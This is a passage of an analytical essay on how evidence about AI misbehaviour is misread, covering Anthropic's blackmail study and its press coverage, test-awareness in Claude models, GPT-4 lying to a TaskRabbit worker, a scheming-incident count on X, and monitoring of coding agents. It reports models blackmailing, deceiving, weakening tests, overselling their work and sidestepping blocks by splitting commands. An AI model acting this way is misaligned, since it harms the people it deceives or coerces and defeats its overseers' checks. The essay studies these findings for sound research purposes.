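A month later, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gave Fortune's readers a fairly full account of the 16-model study. The article calls the experiment highly engineered, explains that the model could only accept replacement or attempt blackmail, and quotes Anthropic's warning that real situations usually offer more choices. It also says that current models are not in a position to act out such scenarios, but it doesn't mention that the testers revised the prompts to get more blackmail or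 that Anthropic knew of no real cases.

The article also wrongly gives DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, so a reader would think that every leading model blackmails at least three times in four under these conditions. 79% was the lowest of the five rates that Anthropic highlighted. In the full results, GPT-4o blackmailed in 15% of runs, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10%, Qwen3-235B in 9%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

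A news headline can make a stronger claim than the article beneath it. A Live Science headline includes the words "Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat and 'let you die'". The article's first sentence says that AI models "can" blackmail and endanger people when their goals conflict with users' decisions, and the second mentions that the emails were fictional. The study supports the word "can", but the headline's "will" makes the behaviour certain, and its "you" replaces an invented executive with the reader. People who see only the headline, in search results or on social media, get only the stronger claim.

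Other coverage described more of the method. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states the forced choice in its title and explains in its first lines that the researchers carefully designed prompts to corner the models. It also reports that all the models committed blackmail. That is true only if one includes a prompt that Anthropic altered for Llama 4 Maverick, which then blackmailed in 12% of runs.

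The story was still circulating a year later. PCWorld (2026) called it "catnip for tech reporters" and told readers that Claude was not spontaneously trying to commit felonies, at least in everyday use. Around the same time, Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quoted Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, as saying on American television that "every single one" of the models went beyond its permissions and burrowed into systems it had no authority to enter. By then the story included a break-in that the study doesn't describe. Anthropic had given the models access to the company's email, and they misused information they were allowed to read.

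A few articles can show that some coverage leaves out the study's conditions, but not how often this happens. Measuring that would require choosing a sample of the coverage by a fixed rule and checking whether each article mentions the setup, the revised prompts and the lack of known real cases. Claims that the press in general sensationalised the study need this kind of evidence, as do claims about how often models blackmail people.

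### The dispute over the study

In July 2025, twelve researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute published a critique of research on scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers loved their animals and collected striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted them.

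Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers who study scheming in AI models risk similar mistakes by relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions, working without a clear theory, and describing models as though they had human intentions. One of their examples is a story about GPT-4, which pretended to be blind so that a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and had to browse the web for the model.

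They accept that the blackmail study shows that models can behave harmfully and unethically. But they argue that it shows relatively little about how inclined the models are to do so or how common such behaviour would be in the real world, because nobody knows what the models would have done in a less contrived situation. Anthropic doesn't claim to have measured real-world prevalence.

Summerfield and colleagues complain about missing controls, though they acknowledge that not every criticism applies to every paper. This complaint fits some of the other research better than it fits the blackmail test. Anthropic ran versions of the test with neither a threat nor a goal conflict, and no model blackmailed anyone. This is good evidence that the threats and conflicts caused the behaviour within the scenario.

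Summerfield and colleagues raise a harder objection. They suggest that some scheming results may be ordinary conflicts between instructions and new information, set in a more menacing story. Nobody is alarmed, for example, if a model told to recommend one dessert wavers after learning that another is better. This explanation is weaker for the blackmail test, because Claude Opus 4 still usually resorted to blackmail when Anthropic removed the goal conflict by giving it no goal to pursue. That result doesn't rule out the related possibility that the model was continuing a story in which blackmail seemed to come next.

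Anthropic researchers replied that this kind of test is meant to find failures. Companies train their models not to blackmail people in any situation, so a single counterexample shows that the training has not fully worked. Controls matter less for finding failures than for estimating how likely a model is to blackmail someone. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* similarly defends such tests as a way to learn that a behaviour exists and which framings bring it out, rather than what a model typically does.

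The researchers also objected, rightly, to how the critique presents their openness. Summerfield and colleagues write that the researchers "admit" in supplementary materials that the scenario excluded other ways to meet the goal. But the main report has a section on this, with examples, and states near the top that the company was searching for scenarios that elicit harm.

The best-known political critic is David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In the Fox Business report, he calls the study irresponsible and says its creators had to revise the prompt "over 200 times" to get a headline-grabbing result. Anthropic's report confirms that the testers revised the prompts to increase misbehaviour but doesn't say how many times, and the Fox Business article gives no source for Sacks's figure. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* mentions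 hundreds of iterations, so the figure may be about right.

If testers needed 200 attempts to produce blackmail, that suggests the behaviour was hard to elicit. It doesn't show that one situation in 200 leads to blackmail, or that blackmail is too rare to matter, because each attempt built on earlier ones and they were not a random sample of what people ask AI models to do. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes timing how long people take to elicit a behaviour, as a guide to how likely it is. That could help to estimate what a determined attacker would achieve. It would be less useful for predicting what happens in an office where nobody is trying to provoke the model.

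Sacks also said that the scenario made blackmail "really the only logical result" and that the model was following instructions. The first claim has some basis, because the testers had removed many of the alternatives, but the models could always accept being replaced, and several usually did. The second claim is weaker, because nobody instructed the models to blackmail Kyle, and Claude Opus 4 still did so in 37% of runs when the prompt told it not to use personal affairs as leverage.

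Finally, Sacks pointed out that a year had passed without any example in real-world use. This bears more directly on the real-world rate than the test does. How much it proves depends on how many agents both had private information and faced a threat during that year, and on whether anyone would have noticed and reported an attempt.

### Who was responsible for the misreading?

Anthropic stated clearly in a note at the start of its study that everything happened in controlled simulations, and wrote in the opening summary that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Reporters who left this out, or who wrote that models "will" resort to blackmail when the evidence showed that they "can", introduced those errors themselves.

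But Anthropic also chose to show only five of the 16 models in the report's first chart, all with blackmail rates of 79% or more. The low rates appear further down, and the finding that no model blackmailed without a threat or a goal conflict comes later still. Nolan's error about the lowest rate matches the first chart, although the full chart shows the correct figure.

An unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the team wanted an example to give policymakers, one "visceral enough to land with people" who were new to the risk. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the comment on his blog (Willison, 2026). This is one person's account, and the published study gives the purpose as early warning. The two aims are compatible, since a warning is more useful if people remember it.

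If the researcher is right, Anthropic wanted the story to be remembered by people who would never read the methods, and it could have foreseen that they would leave the methods out when they repeated it. That doesn't make the study dishonest, and Clark's testimony shows that a vivid account can still include the main limits. But it does make Anthropic more responsible for the misreading than if reporters had happened to find a technical paper. Anthropic was also better placed than anyone else to say, whenever it quoted a rate, that it had searched for prompts that would raise that rate.

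### Lower rates in newer models

Anthropic's later models rarely or never blackmail anyone in the original test. The German news site heise online reports in *Anthropic finds answer* that, according to the company, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on it. The site says the problem is now considered solved.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic reduced the rate of blackmail. They conclude that the main cause of the behaviour was a gap in safety training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its examples of good behaviour were ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When the model was put in charge of a company's email, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction.

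One of their related experiments, on sabotaging research, supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The AI in the blackmail test was called Alex, so even the name may have raised the blackmail rate.

Anthropic first tried training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptation in scenarios much like the tests. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers used examples in which the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations don't resemble the tests, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

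Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. They warn that such training can lower the rate of misbehavior on a test without doing much about the wider problem, and so make the problem harder to detect.

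Anthropic declined to rely on the test for Haiku 4.5, the first model in the run of perfect scores. In a passage of the model's system card quoted by Willison, the company explained that it left out the full results for its blackmail, murder and false-accusation scenarios because the model often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic suspected that the model recognised many more tests than it mentioned, and didn't trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real emergency.

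Researchers tried to measure the effect of this recognition in Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model's internal representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and became active when it read the blackmail emails. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. In the original blackmail scenario, Anthropic reported that the rate of misbehavior rose from zero to about 7%. Claude Opus 4's rate was 96%, so recognition probably doesn't account for all of the improvement, unless the suppression removed only a small part of the recognition.

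Publicity may have made the test less informative too. Language models learn from internet text, which now includes Anthropic's report and many articles about Kyle and his affair. A model trained on these could recognise the scenario and give the right answer. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training on text, called pretraining, predated the June 2025 report. Haiku 4.5 was one of them, so its remarks about being in a test can't have come from pretraining on the report, and the practice scenarios are a likelier source. For models pretrained since the report, a score of zero could reflect better behaviour, familiarity with the test, or both.

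## Are AI scenarios, expert surveys and incident counts misread in the same way?

They are mostly misread in other ways. People have distorted several well-known claims about AI risk, but few of these distortions turn a possibility into a frequency. A US Air Force officer described an imagined event as a test that had taken place. Writers describing an experiment with GPT-4 left out the researcher who had helped the model. Readers took the dates in the scenario *AI 2027* to be firmer than intended, and commentators attributed a survey result to far more people than had given that answer. The clearest example of a possibility being misread as a frequency is a count of AI incidents, which journalists reported as a sign that chatbots are getting worse.

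### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike, but the drone earned points for destroying missiles. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* quotes the society's report of the talk, in which Hamilton says, "We were training it in simulation".

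The story spread quickly, and on 2 June the society published a correction. Hamilton now said he "mis-spoke". He said the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had never tested an armed AI this way, even in a simulation. An Air Force spokesperson said people seemed to have taken the remarks out of context. Hamilton's explanation fits better, because the sentences people quoted do describe a simulation.

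Someone had imagined what a drone might do, but Hamilton described it in the past tense, as something a team had watched happen, so the kind of claim had changed before any journalist repeated it. On social media, the simulation was sometimes left out too. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators…* (2023), by a British fact-checking charity, quotes a widely shared post in which a user wrote that the Air Force "trained an AI drone", which then "started attacking the human operators". The post's text doesn't mention a simulation, although an attached screenshot did.

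Even the correction makes a claim about likelihood, describing the thought experiment as based on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes". Hamilton added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible. But imagining an outcome can't show that it is likely, and experts doubted that this one was even possible. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone…*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, says he doesn't think it could have happened as described. The War Zone similarly questioned how the drone could have attacked its operator without permission if it needed permission for every strike.

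Paul Scharre, who has written several books on military AI, told DefenseScoop that programs trained with rewards do find loopholes. One that was learning to play *Tetris* paused the game just before it would have lost. But Scharre added that the cause is rarely that a program understands its situation and turns on its controllers. The drone story illustrates a real type of fault, but it is no better evidence about any actual drone than an item on a premortem list.

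Shanahan thought the correction made little difference to people who already distrusted the military's use of AI, because they could still say "it could have happened". People who say this are replacing a false report of an event with a claim that the event was possible, which nobody had tested either.

### What a researcher did for GPT-4

The GPT-4 story began with a real experiment. Before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, ARC Evals, the group now called METR, tested whether an early version could gather resources and copy itself. One obstacle was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. In OpenAI's published account, which VICE reprinted, the model messages a TaskRabbit worker, who asks whether it is a robot. The model claims to have a vision impairment, and the worker "then provides the results".

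Summerfield and colleagues criticised retellings that omit the researcher's part. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* contains a transcript, with some of the prompt removed, although Summerfield and colleagues believed the transcript was not public. The table shows who did what.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Decided to hire a person, and suggested TaskRabbit | Researchers, in the prompt |
| Supplied an account, a fake name and a debit card with $250 | Researchers, in the prompt |
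| Wrote the job description and offered $20 | GPT-4 |
| Clicked, typed and took screenshots | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| Thought of asking the worker to solve a CAPTCHA | A researcher |
| Invented the vision impairment | GPT-4 |

GPT-4 advertised for a worker to create an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The worker did this, but GPT-4 met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to pass the puzzle to a second copy of itself, which couldn't have seen the images either. The researcher replaced this plan with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

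As far as the transcript shows, GPT-4 came up with the lie about its eyesight itself. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, it reasoned that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse. The prompt had given it the fake name Mary Brown, so it was already posing as a person, but nothing in the published part told it to tell this lie. The lie kept the worker helping, but the CAPTCHA expired before GPT-4 could submit the answer, so it didn't get into the account.

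In *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2024) tells New York Times readers the story without mentioning any of this help. He writes that GPT-4 "went on the online hiring site TaskRabbit" and that the duped worker helped it solve the puzzle. He concludes that GPT-4 can work out how things look to a person and manipulate them to achieve its goals. The transcript supports part of this, since GPT-4 did tell a stranger a plausible lie, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 came up with the plan or could have carried it out alone.

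Researchers at ARC Evals helped the model when it got stuck on something that seemed trivial, which was reasonable because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. They stopped doing this in later tests. But the result depended on this help, and OpenAI's short account left it out, so the model appears to do everything except solve the puzzle. Harari and others repeated that omission. None of them claimed to know how often GPT-4 deceives people, so they exaggerated its capability rather than misstating a base rate.

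### *AI 2027* and its dates

*AI 2027* is harder to judge because its authors meant part of it as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, an invented American company's AI takes over programming in early 2027 and then AI research, and the company has a superintelligent system by about the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control of the technology.

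Facilitators of scenario workshops usually assign participants a future without claiming that it is likely. Kokotajlo and his coauthors, by contrast, called the story in *AI 2027* a best guess and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They also published separate probabilistic forecasts of when AI would reach particular milestones, so people who read *AI 2027* as a set of predictions were partly right.

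The date in the title is easy to misunderstand, however. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a person. But Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, was 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

The most likely year for AGI in a forecast can differ from the median. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 22% in 2027, 16% in 2028, and less than 10% in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028, and the forecaster sees a 78% chance that AGI arrives in some year other than 2027 or not at all.

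The authors have since revised their dates, and by November 2025 Kokotajlo's median had moved to about 2030. They also added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. In early 2026 they compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario.

Some newspapers reported the revision as a new date for humanity's destruction. In January 2026 a Guardian headline announced that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. But Kokotajlo had revised a forecast of when AI would reach certain abilities. Humanity is destroyed in one of the scenario's two endings, and AI reaching those abilities on schedule would not make that ending happen. The authors published a reply complaining of errors in such articles.

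JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the scenario. A politician could reasonably treat the authors' dates as the opinion of people who have thought hard about the subject. The plot deserves much less confidence, because it combines many uncertain developments and the authors gave probabilities for milestones, not for the whole story.

Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating the revision as proof that the scenario was worthless. Someone whose median moves from 2028 to 2030 still thinks AGI could arrive soon. If 2027 ends without AGI, that will count only moderately against the original forecast, because its authors always thought AGI was more likely to arrive in some other year.

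### "Half of AI researchers"

In surveys, unlike all of these, respondents estimate a probability directly. In another New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) ask readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it have put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. They then report that half of the over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" questioned in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, from future AI.

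The research group AI Impacts ran that survey. It contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (about 17%) responded. Different respondents got different questions, and only some got either of the two questions about extinction that used the essay's wording.

| Cause of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Number who answered | Median answer |
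|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 162 | 10% |

"Half gave at least 10%" is true of the question about control, where half means about 81 people, not 350 or more. Harari and colleagues have a partial defence. A third question, which most respondents answered, asked how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. In response, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example, and the median answer was 5%.

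The two medians in the table conflict. If people go extinct because they can't control AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction, so the first probability can't be lower than the second. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to contradict themselves. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters in Istanbul produced the same pattern in their answers about Poland. Naming a cause seems to have made extinction more convincing.

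Chance could explain a difference between two groups this small, but a much larger survey in 2023 found the same medians, 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control. AI Impacts and its collaborators got answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those they contacted. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so "half" is near the top of the range.

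Low response rates add more uncertainty. If 17% respond and half of them give at least 10%, the share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from about 9% to 91%. The extremes are implausible because they would require everyone who didn't respond to hold the same view. In the 2023 survey, the researchers revealed little about the content before people agreed to take part, so that those most worried about AI would not be more likely to respond.

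The aeroplane comparison wrongly implies that the survey estimates rest on failure data. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they break and consult the accident records of similar aircraft, so if they gave a 10% chance of a crash, passengers would assume that they had such evidence. AI researchers have no reference class of civilisations that built advanced AI. Most respondents had not built the systems in question, since they qualified by publishing a conference paper. A flight also lasts a few hours, whereas the extinction questions in 2022 had no time limit.

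The survey respondents did give probabilities, so this misreading doesn't turn a possibility into a frequency. Harari and colleagues got the denominator wrong and made an opinion sound like an engineering estimate. Their argument for caution doesn't depend on either mistake, since a 5% chance of extinction would be enough to justify it. But a survey of people with no record of forecasting such events can't settle how much weight the 5% deserves.

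### Incidents that people posted on X

Evidence from everyday use should be closer to a real-world rate than any of these. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X (formerly Twitter) from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 for AI misbehaviour, narrowing the posts down in stages. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Britain's AI Security Institute funded the project.

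| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that mention AI, use a word suggesting scheming or shock, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap AI model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a broader category than scheming. An agent that openly ignores an instruction qualifies, for example. About three-quarters of the incidents (516) got the lowest qualifying score, which the team used when the evidence was partial, the behaviour was fairly minor, or there was some doubt about credibility. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9.

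In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing the volunteer of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which included nothing like this. In other cases, an agent that was blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them, and a coding assistant invented data to make it look as though it had fixed a fault.

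Real-world incidents are better evidence than laboratory tests that AI systems can misbehave, because nobody designed the situations to produce misbehaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call such cases "real-world proofs of existence". They caution that the most damaging incidents, such as deleted databases, may be plain mistakes by systems that misunderstood what the user wanted.

### Why the count gives no rate

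Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives about 0.4%, but this isn't the share of conversations in which AI systems scheme. The 183,420 posts were already the ones that looked most like reports of misbehaviour. People rarely post screenshots of an assistant following instructions, so the denominator leaves out nearly all uneventful sessions.

The number of incidents that the researchers count in a month, N, depends on three quantities:

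N = U × r × q.

U is the number of sessions that people have with AI systems, r is the real-world rate, and q is the share of incidents that somebody notices, posts on X with an image, and words in a way that the search picks up. The team found 319 incidents in the final month, which means there were about 32,000 that month if q is one in 100, or about 32 million if q is one in 100,000. Nobody outside the AI companies knows U, and nobody knows q.

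The same formula shows why growth in N is hard to interpret. The team found 65 incidents in the first month, so the count rose 4.9-fold over five months. If the number of sessions doubled and people became about two and a half times as likely to post what went wrong, N would rise by about that much even if AI systems misbehaved just as often as before.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether people had just started talking about the subject more. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The count of incidents still almost tripled after dividing by the larger of these increases, which is good evidence that more discussion doesn't explain the whole rise. The team's statistical tests also indicate that the rise is very unlikely to be a random fluctuation.

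These comparisons adjust for attention but not for use. During those months, companies released several models suited to agent work, along with OpenClaw, free software for running agents. An agent that deletes someone's files leaves a clear record, which makes a better screenshot than a chatbot's odd remark and would probably score higher. As people move from chatbots to agents, the share of posts that qualify as incidents could rise even if each agent becomes no more likely to misbehave.

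The researchers acknowledge that the rise could come from more agents, heavier use or changes in reporting, and that to estimate propensity they would need to know how many times a model could have schemed but didn't. Elsewhere they are less careful. The abstract describes an increase in "real-world incidents", although they measured only an increase in the incidents they found, and the discussion says that incidents "are increasing sharply".

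They also think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, because many users never post. This is a convincing reason to think the total number of incidents is higher than their count, but their data don't provide a rate. Errors by the AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, could also push the count up. On a test set of 52 posts, it agreed with the human reviewers slightly better than they agreed with each other, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a small rate of false alarms. If the judge wrongly accepted one post in 500, that alone would produce about 370 of the 895 qualifying posts.

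### How the press and the OECD reported it

Common Dreams, an American news site, wrote that the researchers had found "nearly 700 incidents of scheming", dropping the word "related". Several headlines changed more than that. The News International said that chatbots were "getting worse at following instructions", and Gadget Review that "AI obedience is crumbling". Several sites reported, in slightly different headlines, that the number of chatbots ignoring human instructions was increasing. The team had counted incidents, not chatbots, and a rising count doesn't show that any chatbot has become less obedient.

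These headlines come from a page of the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects news reports about harm from AI. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) groups 15 articles about the study and logs them as one "AI incident", although the study is itself a count of incidents. Anyone who uses the monitor to follow trends would therefore count the study's publication as an incident, and could count some of the underlying events twice if they have their own entries.

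An AI system generated the entry's explanation and made a similar error. It wrote that the chatbots' actions "pose risks to critical infrastructure and military applications" and treated those risks as meeting the criteria for harm to critical infrastructure, although Shaffer Shane and colleagues had raised military use as a worry about the future. For one of the 15 articles, the system instead called the same study a "hazard", meaning that harm was only possible. The OECD warns that entries don't represent its official views.

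Another collection shows how much a count depends on the method. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, gathered for a risk report covering February and March 2026 and updated since. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and deceived someone. The totals of 44 and 698 differ because the two teams searched in different places and used different criteria for including cases, so neither number estimates how often agents misbehave.

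### Which cases are the same error?

| What people repeated | What the evidence supports | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| An Air Force drone attacked its operator | Someone imagined that a drone might | The kind of claim and the tense |
| GPT-4 hired and tricked a worker to get past a CAPTCHA | GPT-4 told a lie of its own during a test in which a researcher helped it | The condition |
| Experts predict AGI in 2027 and, in some versions, a date for human extinction | 2027 was the authors' most likely year, and extinction was one of two endings | The degree of certainty and the kind of claim |
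| Half of over 700 leading researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction | About half of 162 conference authors did, on one wording of the question | The denominator |
| Chatbots disobey more and more often | People posted more, and better documented, cases of disobedience | The kind of claim, from a count to a rate |

Only the coverage of the incident count is a clear example of reading a possibility as a frequency. The study shows that certain behaviour happens in real use, but headline writers presented it as evidence of how often the behaviour happens, or at least of how fast it is spreading. The researchers' wording made this misreading easier. *AI 2027* is a partial example, because some readers treated its detailed and unlikely plot as being as credible as the authors' forecasts about dates.

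Like the blackmail coverage, the TaskRabbit story left out the testers' contribution, but in this case people overstated GPT-4's ability. The survey's probabilities were real, but people were wrong about who had given them and on what basis. The drone story involves the most basic mistake, since the event it describes never happened.

Asking for a denominator would have exposed the problem with the incident headlines and with the "half of AI researchers" claim. It wouldn't have helped with the drone story, where the question was whether the test had taken place, or with the GPT-4 story, where the question was who had done what.

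## Can the real-world rate be measured, and what can be decided without it?

Companies that run AI systems can measure some real-world rates from their records of how people use them. This works best for behaviour that is fairly common and easy to spot. For rare or hidden behaviour, they can often establish only an upper limit on the rate, and they may have to decide what to do about a harm before anyone knows how often it happens.

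### Sampling real use

The simplest way to estimate a real-world rate is to sample sessions at random and count how many contain the behaviour. Each setup then appears in the sample about as often as in real use, so researchers don't need to know P(s), the share of sessions in which a setup arises.

Checking the sessions is harder. Nobody can read millions of them, so companies usually have an AI monitor read them and people review a small share. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monitor reads 1 million sessions and flags 2,000. Reviewers read a random 200 of the flagged sessions and confirm 100, which suggests that about 1,000 of the 2,000 are real cases. They also read 5,000 of the sessions that the monitor passed and find one real case. That suggests the monitor missed about 200 cases, but one case is so little evidence that the 95% range runs from about 5 to 1,100, and this accounts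 for most of the uncertainty in the total.

False alarms can be just as numerous. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and it flagged 29,896. A second pass checked whether the quoted evidence supported each claim and kept only 53.9% of them. In the false alarms, GPT-5.4 had typically flagged behaviour that the developer hadn't minded, or attributed something to the agent that couldn't be verified from the log. Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

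The team counted only failures that a developer objected to in the chat. The count therefore missed failures that developers fixed by hand without comment, and cases where the agent misled them. This makes the method weakest at detecting deception, the failure that worries people most.

The research lab Transluce used some of the same public sessions and got much lower figures, because it looked for something narrower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions and two behaviours. In "monitor evasion", an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission, for example by switching off a test. In "overselling", it tells the user the work is in better shape than the evidence supports. An AI judge counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and a second model then argued the opposite side of each severe case. Severe evasion appeared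 in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes, or about 0.8 per session. The two results are compatible because Tang and colleagues counted ordinary misunderstandings, such as an agent that built an endlessly scrolling page when the developer wanted numbered ones. About 90% of their episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced the developer's trust, rather than doing irreversible damage. A writer who quoted "the rate of misalignment" without defining misalignment could choose either figure.

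Even the 1.9% depends heavily on who was in the sample. One user supplied almost half of the severe evasion cases, so without that user the rate would be about 1%. This user's sessions contained detailed review rules, which gave the agents something to evade. Many other sessions had no review process, so evasion couldn't happen in them. If, hypothetically, half of the sessions had a review process, the rate among those would be 3.8%.

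Searching real traffic for failures can also overstate a rate. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then has AI judges work out whether the model was at fault. In one such case, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all their data. The model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in conversations with worsening mood as in others.

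This is a good way to find unknown problems, but the conversations aren't a random sample. Suppose mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those and 1% of the rest contain a violation. The overall rate would then be 1.05%, about half the rate in the conversations OpenAI searched. About 90% of violations would be in conversations it didn't search.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

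OpenAI has monitored a much larger body of work by the coding agents its staff use. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the full record of each session, including the agent's written reasoning, and assigns a severity level within 30 minutes. In about five months it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, and none triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming.

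| OpenAI's label | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Common (each under 1% of traffic) | Getting around restrictions; misreporting what the agent did; hiding doubts from the user |
| Uncommon | Asking for needless confirmations; cheating, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes |
| Rare but severe | Sending data to unapproved services; destroying files or stopping running processes |
| Very rare (a handful of cases each) | Obeying instructions hidden in retrieved data; trying to manipulate a monitor |
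| Never confirmed in real use | Scheming, sabotage, deliberate underperformance |

If the total was 30 million, 1,000 alerts would be one in 30,000. This isn't the rate of moderately bad behaviour in ordinary work, because many alerts came from staff who were trying to provoke the agents. OpenAI also counted alerts by conversation but the total by trajectory, which may be a different unit. "Under 1%" is only a ceiling, so on a total of 30 million, a "common" behaviour could have occurred anywhere from a few thousand to nearly 300,000 times.

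The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, as well as others. This is only modest evidence of its accuracy, because employees are most likely to notice blatant misbehaviour. It also caught every attempt in a test where an agent tried to sabotage OpenAI's code, but OpenAI considers that test unrealistically easy. The company acknowledges that it can't yet say how many real cases the monitor misses. Outside reviewers later found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

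Records of real use can also show which setups cause trouble. One agent that had been denied access tried to get past what it took for security software by splitting its commands into small, innocent-looking steps. OpenAI found that the developer's instructions had accidentally encouraged such workarounds. After OpenAI rewrote the instructions, the behaviour became less frequent but didn't stop.

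### What it means to find no cases

A count of zero doesn't imply a rate of zero. If a behaviour has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

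| Clean runs | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
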